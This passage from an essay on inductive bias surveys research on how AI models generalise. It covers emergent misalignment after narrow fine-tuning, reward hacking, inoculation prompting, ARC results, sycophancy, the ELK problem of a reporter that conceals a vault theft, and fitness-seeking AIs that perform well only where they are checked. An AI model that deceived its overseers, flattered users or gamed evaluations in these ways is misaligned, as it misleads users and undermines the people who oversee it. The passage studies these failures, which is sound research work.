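That theory is a reasonable guess because, in ordinary text, old bird names are more likely to come from an old book than from a modern writer with one odd habit. More old names would not be evidence against it, since both explanations predict them equally well.

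Greater knowledge contributed to this error, because a model that knew nothing about the nineteenth century could not have generalised in this way. Both the false explanation and the bias towards it came from what the model learned before fine-tuning. It is less clear that the model inferred anything about the date, since fine-tuning might only have strengthened an old-fashioned way of answering.

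### Broad and narrow misbehaviour

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also began to express anti-human views in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data fit both "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously", and the models partly adopted the broader rule.

Harmless data can also have this effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not by training on popular tastes. They suggest that the model infers malign intent from the odd answers and shifts its general character to match. If so, it has again adopted a false explanation, because the answers came from researchers studying generalisation.

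In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models to learn the narrow behaviour alone by penalising changes to their answers on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the training data more efficiently, and random changes to the parameters damaged it less. These differences would explain why ordinary training reaches the broad solution first.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for narrow solutions, but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while behaving better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so part of the outcome depends on what the model had already learned.

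Most attempts to stop a trained behaviour from spreading to other subjects work by weakening the behaviour itself. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trained behaviour inside and outside the subject of their training. On a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the two rates fell close to a straight line, and the line was similar across sizes of Qwen and Llama models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so it misbehaved less elsewhere mainly because it had learned the narrow behaviour less well. Training only the later layers, however, reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour while preserving most of the narrow learning.

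*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments that trained models under prompts assigning them a character, such as a playful mentor or a competitor. In some runs, the model first learned to respond under the prompt as it normally would without it. After this step, behaviour learned under the prompt spread more widely in all nine conditions. For reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, a measure of how far the behaviour stayed within its training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 with the competitor prompt. A model seems more likely to adopt a broad rule when the training examples resemble its usual way of acting.

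Larger models may also be more susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that its correlation with model size was 0.67 after training on code and 0.90 after training on medical data. The effect was consistent in models with over 200 billion parameters but not in those with under 70 billion. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in models of many sizes, and describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

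Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that the same answers can score quite differently under another judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the basic effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. A difference in answer length was most of the reason a handful of good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, and the apparent cure disappeared when the researchers equalised the lengths. Explanations based on small differences in misalignment scores therefore need caution.

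### Changing the rule with a prompt

Tan and colleagues found that they could change which rule a model learns without changing any of its training answers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to other subjects. When they instead added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish in ordinary letters. They call the method inoculation prompting.

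Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment in all three cases tested (insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes). The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction.

Whether an instruction worked as an inoculation depended on its content. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

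Tan and colleagues explain the results in terms of surprise. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction reduces the surprise from about 6.6 bits to 0.07 bits, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Both "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to" fit the new training data, but the model already follows the second rule.

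Under the second rule, the model can still show the trait when a prompt calls for it. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misbehaviour, although this prompt had not appeared in its training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that uses an invented word in the training instructions. On test questions similar to the training data, the misalignment score rose from 0.21 without a cue to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine. Even prompts that negated the instruction often triggered the behaviour, so the model had partly learned to respond to the word rather than to the meaning of the sentence.

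The method also depends on adding the instruction to the right examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) measured how often a trait appeared under other prompts when some of the training data had been sorted incorrectly. The trait appeared more often at every error rate tested when some examples of it lacked the instruction, whereas adding the instruction to harmless examples made comparatively little difference. A training example that shows the trait without the instruction contradicts the rule "only when told to", just as a coin in the middle of a level contradicts "go right".

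## Whether more capable models choose the intended rule more often

If intelligence leads learners to the true explanation, stronger models should choose the intended rule more often than weaker ones when two rules fit the same examples. Comparisons across models test this prediction, but a stronger model usually differs from a weaker one in several ways. It may have more parameters, more training text and more practice at following instructions, and any of these can change its inductive bias. Warstadt and colleagues, for instance, found that more pretraining shifted models from relying on surface patterns towards relying on grammar.

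### A trend that reversed

In 2022, researchers ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the 11 tasks they found. One winning task, hindsight neglect, gave models examples that fit two rules.

Each question in this task describes a bet and its result, and the model must determine whether the bet was worth taking. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of winning $50 and a 90% chance of losing $20. The expected value is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 20, or −$13, so the right answer is no, even if the person wins. The prompt begins with solved examples, but *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that they mislead because the bettor always won money when the expected value was positive and lost money when it was negative. A model could therefore have learned to judge a bet by either its expected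 value or its result.

For a time, larger models did worse on this task than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend in 2023, answering almost every question correctly, according to OpenAI. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already found that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then rose in the largest models. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on all the tasks that had shown inverse scaling.

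These results concern models several generations old, but they still show that a trend over one range of sizes may not continue. Performance can also improve with size and then decline, as it did on another of the prize's tasks, which tested whether models resist instructions hidden in a text.

A plausible explanation for hindsight neglect is that mid-sized models got good at copying the pattern in the examples before they got good at using the question itself. The examples fit both rules, but anyone who knows what makes a bet worth taking has a reason to prefer expected value. GPT-4 could use that knowledge, while the CoinRun agent had no comparable knowledge.

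### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. Skill alone is a poor measure, because a designer can produce it by building in the answers or supplying unlimited practice.

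Suppose one program wins 80% of its games at a new board game after a million practice games, and another does so after 20. The second is more intelligent by this definition, provided its designers didn't build in what the first had to learn. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, scores only the rewards an agent earns.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to apply his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only ideas that people acquire in early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. Because each puzzle has a new rule and only a few examples, practice should also help less.

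The solver still needs a suitable inductive bias, because it must choose a rule that agrees with the designer's on the test grid. A learner that represents the grid as a set of objects has an advantage over an equally efficient learner that represents it only as a list of numbers. ARC therefore tests both whether a learner shares certain human expectations and how efficiently it uses them.

A suitable method can also make up for a model's small size. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that neural networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining had become competitive on the puzzles. Many of the 2025 entries repeatedly revised a program for each puzzle in response to feedback.

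### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. Suppose the top object disappears in every example. If the grids are written as text, with a number for each colour, the top object might also have the highest number each time. A model that deletes the object with the highest number would then pass if the top object in the test grid also had the highest number.

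*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced puzzles that make such luck easier to detect. It groups the puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside", and varies each concept in many ways. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people, 52% for the program that had won an earlier ARC contest and 25% for GPT-4.

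*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), by Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues, tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the ConceptARC puzzles. The researchers asked for a written rule as well as the finished grid. They gave each model one attempt and tested the models both with and without programming tools.

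When the puzzles were in text form, the best models were as accurate as people, but their rules described the intended concept less often than people's did and relied more on surface features that happened to work. When the researchers showed the puzzles as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, though they often still wrote the intended rule and then failed to apply it.

Accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how often a model finds the intended rule. Some of the improvement since GPT-4 came from rules the puzzle designers didn't intend. The written rules are also imperfect evidence, because a model may not describe the way it actually produced a grid. But the experiment distinguishes correct prediction from a correct underlying theory better than a score can.

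### Current ARC results

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the original puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score, 95.8%, in ARC Prize's results table, which runs to 20 November 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table gives scores for which the harness is known.

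| Model | Month in 2026 | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | Standard | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The results table also lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November, but doesn't list the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 is close to the Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores may come from that harness too and can't be assumed to continue the Standard scores.

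TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with extra reasoning turned off, 34 points above its best Standard score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had a similar effect on Sol. A low score in these games is weak evidence about inductive bias, because a model that loses its working theory between moves may fail even if it would have chosen the right one.

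Even so, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol when both used the Standard harness, so a change of harness cannot explain the difference. On this test, newer models are much better than older ones at finding rules that work.

### Wrong theories in unfamiliar games

The games also show how models go wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning. AI coding tools compared each record with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

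In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, so its success gave Opus no reason to doubt the theory. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus turned its theory into a new one, that clicking each target would fill it, and never recovered.

Both models also explained the unfamiliar games by comparing them to familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combinations of keys as a version of Breakout. Like the model trained on old bird names, it could not have made this mistake without extensive prior knowledge.

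ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail differently. Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 proposed a wider range of ideas, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect and then went back to suggesting that the game might be Tetris or Pong.

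GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to study it in a separate mode designed to draw out explanations. That mode may have changed how the model played, which weakens the comparison.

By September, these failures were much less of an obstacle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept compact notes on the objects in a game, the rules and its plans. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. In another setup that let it write code, it wrote a program for one game that checked its predictions against what happened.

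This is good evidence that capability brings correct prediction under changed conditions, since later levels can require rules that earlier ones did not. A false theory that works on one level will often fail on another, and Astra completed nearly all the levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from more efficient learning and how much from better prior knowledge of games, the distinction Chollet wanted to measure.

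### Choosing one's own experiments

A player in ARC-AGI-3 can collect new evidence, unlike the solver of a static puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 preview 30 day learnings* therefore proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently an agent turns information from its environment into a working strategy. The number of moves an agent makes is an estimate of how much experience it needed.

Some models do well on static puzzles and poorly on these games. In ARC Prize's results table, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% and 2.55%. Differences in memory may account for some of the gap. Still, inferring a rule from examples someone else has chosen is clearly not enough to do well on the games.

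Just as setting X or Y by hand can show which is the cause, an experiment can separate rival physical laws that fit every passive record. Suppose a force between two bodies follows

F = m₁ × m₂ / r²

and that in every recorded case m₂ happens to equal r. The force is then also equal to m₁ / r, so a learner could conclude that the second body's mass has no effect. More records with the same coincidence would not help. Doubling m₂ while keeping r fixed settles the matter, because the true law predicts twice the force and the rival predicts no change.

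Capability matters more when a model chooses its own experiments than when it predicts passively, because a more capable model chooses more informative tests. If there are 1,024 possible laws and each experiment rules out half of those that remain, ten experiments are enough to leave one. If each rules out only 1%, it takes about 690. A capable agent could therefore find the true law in ten experiments, when a weaker agent would still have hundreds of candidates.

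NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, tests this ability in language models. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the benchmark's 324 tasks, which cover 12 areas of physics. The designers altered familiar laws so that a model couldn't recall them from its training text. A model chooses which experiments to run and then states the hidden equation. It succeeds only if its equation is equivalent to the true one. This is a stricter test than forecasting, because a formula that fits the measurements but has the wrong form fails.

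Zheng and colleagues found that leading models could discover some of the laws, but their success fell sharply as the surrounding system became more complicated. A tool for running code helped weaker models but could make stronger ones worse. The stronger models tended to stop exploring too early and use the tool to refine a formula that was good enough. Improving a formula's fit can therefore make a model less likely to find the law if it replaces the search for evidence.

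An agent can also fail because the experiments it is allowed to run cannot reveal the answer. According to *LLM-IDEA* (2026), automated research systems rarely check whether they are stuck for this reason or because they propose poor theories. Its test keeps the law the same and changes only what the agent can observe, so that the law is identifiable in one version and provably not in the other. Greater capability should not help in the second version, and an agent that confidently reports a law there must be relying on its inductive bias.

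Other tests in this family also treat accurate prediction as only part of the goal. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an agent places test particles in worlds with unusual force laws and watches their paths through noisy measurements. The designers judge a proposed law by how well it predicts the paths of new particles, but they hold that prediction alone doesn't capture a theory's value. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses rooms where one law of ordinary physics may have changed. One room is normal, so the test can catch an agent that reports a strange law where none exists.

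*EurekaBench* (2026) compares agents with human scientists on problems such as turbulence in fusion reactors and the flow of ice shelves. The strongest of the seven agents predicted almost as accurately as the scientists, but its proposed mechanisms scored far lower for insight. The orbit-trained transformers similarly forecast well without learning the force. Insight is harder to grade than a forecast, though, and a low insight score does not prove that a mechanism is false.

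### Whether capable models converge on one representation

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data.

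Researchers can test this by comparing neighbours. They give two models the same set of items and find, for each item, the ten others that each model represents as most similar to it. If the two lists for "violin" share seven items, the overlap is 0.7. Other measures compare the arrangement of the whole set, including how far apart distant items are.

Gröger and colleagues re-tested the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They were concerned that larger models can score higher by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper models have more layers to compare. In the same way, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8.

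To correct for this, they shuffled the items to remove any real correspondence and measured how much similarity remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely vanished. Larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. For example, two models might both place "violin" next to "cello" but disagree about how close they are.

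The correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying it to the best match across layers can itself make a trend in overall similarity disappear. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence for local agreement is stronger because it survived the correction.

Even if models converged fully, that would not show what they were converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for alignment overwhelming but notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are aligning to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests the modest reading that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, and objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this.

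The objection seems right, because a shared inductive bias could lead models to the same false theory if most of them learn from much the same text with similar architectures. For example, networks that all preferred the same mixture of Locatello's hidden factors would agree perfectly but still be wrong. Convergence across text and images is better evidence than convergence among language models, because the data sources differ more. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so both sources reflect many of the same human choices about what to notice.

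### Stronger models share more errors

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated. Convergence on the truth alone would not obviously explain this correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

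Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so it matters to count only the questions that both get wrong. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases, using a measure that also includes the probabilities models give to their answers.

Part of this may be harmless. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points out that its measure treats all wrong answers alike, although a good model is more likely to choose those closer to the truth. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong are harder and may contain more of these near misses. Some answer keys are also wrong, so two models that both give the true answer to such a question would count as sharing an error.

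Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose three models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. If their errors are independent and spread evenly, all three are right with probability 0.729 and all three give the same wrong answer with probability 0.00011. The odds that a unanimous answer is right are then about 6,600 to 1. If the models always make the same errors, the odds are only 9 to 1, the same as for one model's answer. Asking a fourth model trained on the same text would then add nothing, but an experiment for which the rival answers predict different results could still expose the error.

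## When the data are human judgements

Language models can share an error because the people who wrote their training text made it. Developers can introduce errors in the same way when they turn a model into an assistant, since they usually train it on answers that people have written or approved. A person who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark that statement as true because they believe it, although the capital is Canberra.

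The strongest reading of the claim about intelligence is that a capable learner will find the true hidden cause of its data. When the data are human judgements, that cause is what people believed, so a learner that found it would model the people and repeat their mistakes. The reading about changed conditions becomes ambiguous, because success on questions harder than any in the training data could mean predicting what people would say or giving the right answer. A learner cannot do both when people would be wrong.

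Where people are reliable, their labels fit "this is true" and "people think this is true" equally well. The data then have the same ambiguity as the CoinRun levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

### Two ways to answer a question

Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, imagines an AI that does a job, such as making money for its owner, and also answers questions about the world. Its developers train it on people's answers to questions that people can answer reliably. Suppose the AI buys a stock because it has inferred that two companies' executives are in talks and will soon announce a merger. Christiano wants it to report the talks and the expected merger when asked, so that whatever it knows for the job also appears in its answers.

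He describes two policies that would do well in this training. Under the intended policy, the AI answers honestly and as well as it can. Under what he calls the instrumental policy, it says whatever gets a low loss, for instance by predicting how a person would answer. The two policies give different answers to questions that people could not have answered by themselves.

Christiano's reason for optimism is that an AI that does its job well must already have a model of the world. There may be a simple way to translate that model into ordinary language, in which case training might easily produce honest answers. He has the impression that many optimists in machine learning expect to find some strategy that gets models to generalise this way once they are smart enough. This expectation is close to the claim that intelligence leads to the truth.

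He also gives reasons for pessimism. People make predictable mistakes, and an AI that predicts those mistakes gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly. An AI whose job involves predicting people can reuse that ability to predict their answers, whereas it might have to build a translator between its concepts and ours from nothing. The translator will be especially complicated if those concepts differ greatly. Changing the loss function doesn't remove the problem, because the AI could learn to game the new one wherever people can't tell good answers from bad.

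### What a mistake costs

The effect of human mistakes can be worked out for an idealised learner that minimises total description length, which is the length of its theory plus the number of bits needed to record the labels given that theory. Suppose that people label yes-or-no statements and get 5% of them wrong, always in ways that someone who understood them could predict. The honest theory treats these errors as noise. It gives the true answer a probability of 95%, so a correct label costs 0.074 bits and a mistaken one costs 4.32 bits. The average is

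0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits per label

A theory that models the human predicts every label, so it needs no extra bits to encode them, but suppose that it takes 2,000 more bits to state than the honest theory. The honest theory needs 0.286 bits per label, so after 1,000 labels it has used 286 bits on them and its total is still far shorter. The totals are equal after 2,000 / 0.286, or about 7,000, labels. After 10,000 labels the human-modelling theory's total is about 860 bits shorter, which in Solomonoff's weighting is a ratio of 2⁸⁶⁰ to 1 in its favour.

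| Labels with predictable errors | Cost to the honest theory, bits per label | Labels before the human-modelling theory wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | 7,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 175,000 |
| None | 0 | Never |

Careful labelling therefore only delays the change, and collecting more labels of the same quality brings it closer. The theory of the human need not be perfect. If it identifies only the 10% of questions on which people do no better than chance, it still overtakes its rival after about 10,700 labels.

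In the last row, the labels contain no errors, so the two theories fit equally well no matter how many labels are added. The honest theory stays ahead only because the example assumes it is shorter. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point: if nobody makes a mistake in the training answers, the AI has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling questioners what they believe. Its inductive bias alone then determines which of the two it learns to do.

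The 2,000-bit figure is invented, and the real one could be much smaller or even negative. A model that has learned to predict human writing already contains much of the information needed to predict human opinions.

The calculation also leaves out a compromise theory: answer honestly except where people share a particular misconception. If the misconception takes 100 bits to describe and accounts for all the errors, this theory becomes preferable to the plain honest one after about 350 labels. The full model of the human never becomes preferable to the compromise, because both fit perfectly and the compromise is 1,900 bits shorter. A learner that adopted the compromise would repeat one mistake and be honest about everything else. But people have many misconceptions, and a long enough list of them would take more bits than a model of the person who holds them.

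### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that operates a vault protecting a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of its plans may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor could forecast the misleading footage only by taking the tampering into account, so in some sense it has information that its owners lack.

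To extract this information, the developers attach a "reporter", which has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that would answer these cases correctly. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any of the points inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and gives the answer that a person who saw them would believe. After a well-hidden theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

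The researchers look for a training method that would work in the worst case. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a way it could fail. The builder's early proposals all try to obtain labels that a human simulator would get wrong.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the results. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong, but one that simulates an extremely thorough person, who checks all 100, gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

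The builder then proposes using AI assistants to speed up science, so that people learn the missing physics and can label such attacks. The breaker answers that training a network may take less computing power than acquiring the same knowledge through anything resembling science. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why. People would then still know less than the predictor unless they used far more computing power than it took to train.

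Each time the labels improve, a reporter can still match them by simulating a more sophisticated human. Greater capability doesn't decide between the reporters, because it makes both translation and simulation easier. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data are not enough and that the method needs an inductive bias towards the direct translator.

Researchers have proposed ways to supply one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest to solve the problem, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then describing the one it chose. Its answers would vary as required without revealing what the predictor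 had inferred.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but give little evidence of how often it would. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks don't reason as neatly as the ones in their examples, and that it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find when both fit the data.

### Choosing the bias deliberately

Imitative generalisation is an attempt to replace the network's inductive bias with a human one. Barnes (2021) explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* with a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits these labels, and so does "it's a husky if the bottom half of the picture has a lot of white pixels". A network may well learn the pixel rule, which a person would find absurd and which fails on a husky standing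 on grass.

The method searches for written instructions, z, that get the highest value of

log prior(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z)

The prior is how plausible a person finds the instructions, and the sum measures how well a person who followed them would predict the known labels. Suppose both husky rules fit the photographs equally well, and people find the first 10,000 times as plausible as the second. The first rule then remains 10,000 times as probable, whether there are ten photographs or ten million.

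Nobody could read every possible set of instructions, so networks learn to imitate human judgements. People judge the plausibility of a sample of instructions and use some of them to label photographs, and networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. The search uses these imitations to find the best set of instructions, z. People then follow z to label a sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass, so the step from snow to grass depends on human judgement. A final network learns to imitate those labels. Each network handles only cases like its training examples, so the method relies on the weakest reading of the claim, that networks predict correctly on similar data.

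It is hard to find a form for z. A text that held everything a vision network knows about pictures would be extremely long, and some of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The notes might be wrong. For instance, a snow detector might be labelled as a husky detector, and that label would fit the training photographs just as well. A person checking the network would have to notice that the detector responds to snow and ignores ears and fur.

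*Notes on Learning the Prior* cites a podcast interview in which Barnes said that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right. It also describes how Christiano came to think that z would have to reflect the structure of the network it was meant to replace. Using the method would then require understanding that network, which is already the goal of interpretability research. The Eliciting Latent Knowledge report adds a counterexample. The instructions that predict best might describe the world without anything that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and people who adopted them could no longer answer questions about either.

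A human prior is well suited to judging what "husky" refers to, because people decide what the word means. We have less reason to trust it about unfamiliar physics, where the true theory may look as absurd as the rule about white pixels. Strong evidence would outweigh the prior if the theories predicted different labels, but the method is meant for cases where they predict the same ones.

### Which policy trained models adopt

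Flattery by AI assistants gives some evidence of what real systems learn from human judgements. Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that match their views. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that several leading assistants often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed a false belief to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

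Such cases show that training can reward pleasing people over informing them, as the label calculation suggests. They don't show that the models simulate a human rater, because a simpler habit of agreeing with the user would produce the same behaviour. A flattering model may still answer honestly when nothing in the conversation indicates what the user thinks.

Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation are more encouraging. They use a weak model in place of the fallible human and test whether a stronger model trained on its labels can become more accurate than its teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the design in 2023. They measured success as the share of the gap the student closes between its teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach if trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the same model trained on correct labels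 scores 80%, the student has closed half the gap.

GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks when it learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2, with an extra term in the loss that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. Larger students also agreed less with their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. This supports Christiano's optimistic case, since the strong models seem to have used the labels to identify the task and then relied on their own knowledge. But the students closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two replies people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

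Burns and colleagues also pointed out that human errors may be much easier for a model trained on human writing to imitate than the errors of a small network. In the label calculation, it might take many thousands of bits to describe how GPT-2 goes wrong, and far fewer to describe how people do. A strong model could therefore ignore a weak model's mistakes and still learn to reproduce human ones.

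Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives a less favourable view of more recent systems. It argues that misalignment has been moving towards "fitness-seeking", and that the main near-term danger is that AIs will try to perform well only in ways that people can check. This behaviour resembles Christiano's instrumental policy, but the paper's claim is a judgement about a trend, not a measurement of how often models follow either policy. Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns without changing its training answers, and its success suggests that developers have some influence over the outcome.

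### Whether reality corrects goals as well as beliefs

New footage will show if the vault's predictor is wrong about the camera, but only human labels can show that the reporter is wrong. Yudkowsky made this argument more generally in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that observations correct false beliefs, because these lead to wrong predictions, but not a goal that produces the desired behaviour in training and something else later. He concluded that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intended.

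Suppose a quirk in the training data teaches a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. Later it has to write code that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation gives nonsense. A capable model can trace the fault to a wrong logarithm and recalculate it, and does so because the mistake prevents it from doing what it is trying to do.

Suppose that training meant to make a model nice also occasionally rewards flattery. The model ends up with a goal that mixes niceness with making people dependent on it. It may notice this, but the mixed goal causes no obvious failure that would force the model to correct it. The model would use its existing goals to decide how to change them, and those goals may favour dropping the niceness as easily as the flattery.

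Similarly, people try to correct some evolved responses when circumstances change, but not others. A surge of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but hinders them in a mathematics exam, so people learn to calm themselves. The desire for sex became less useful for reproduction once contraception existed, but most people don't think that needs correcting.

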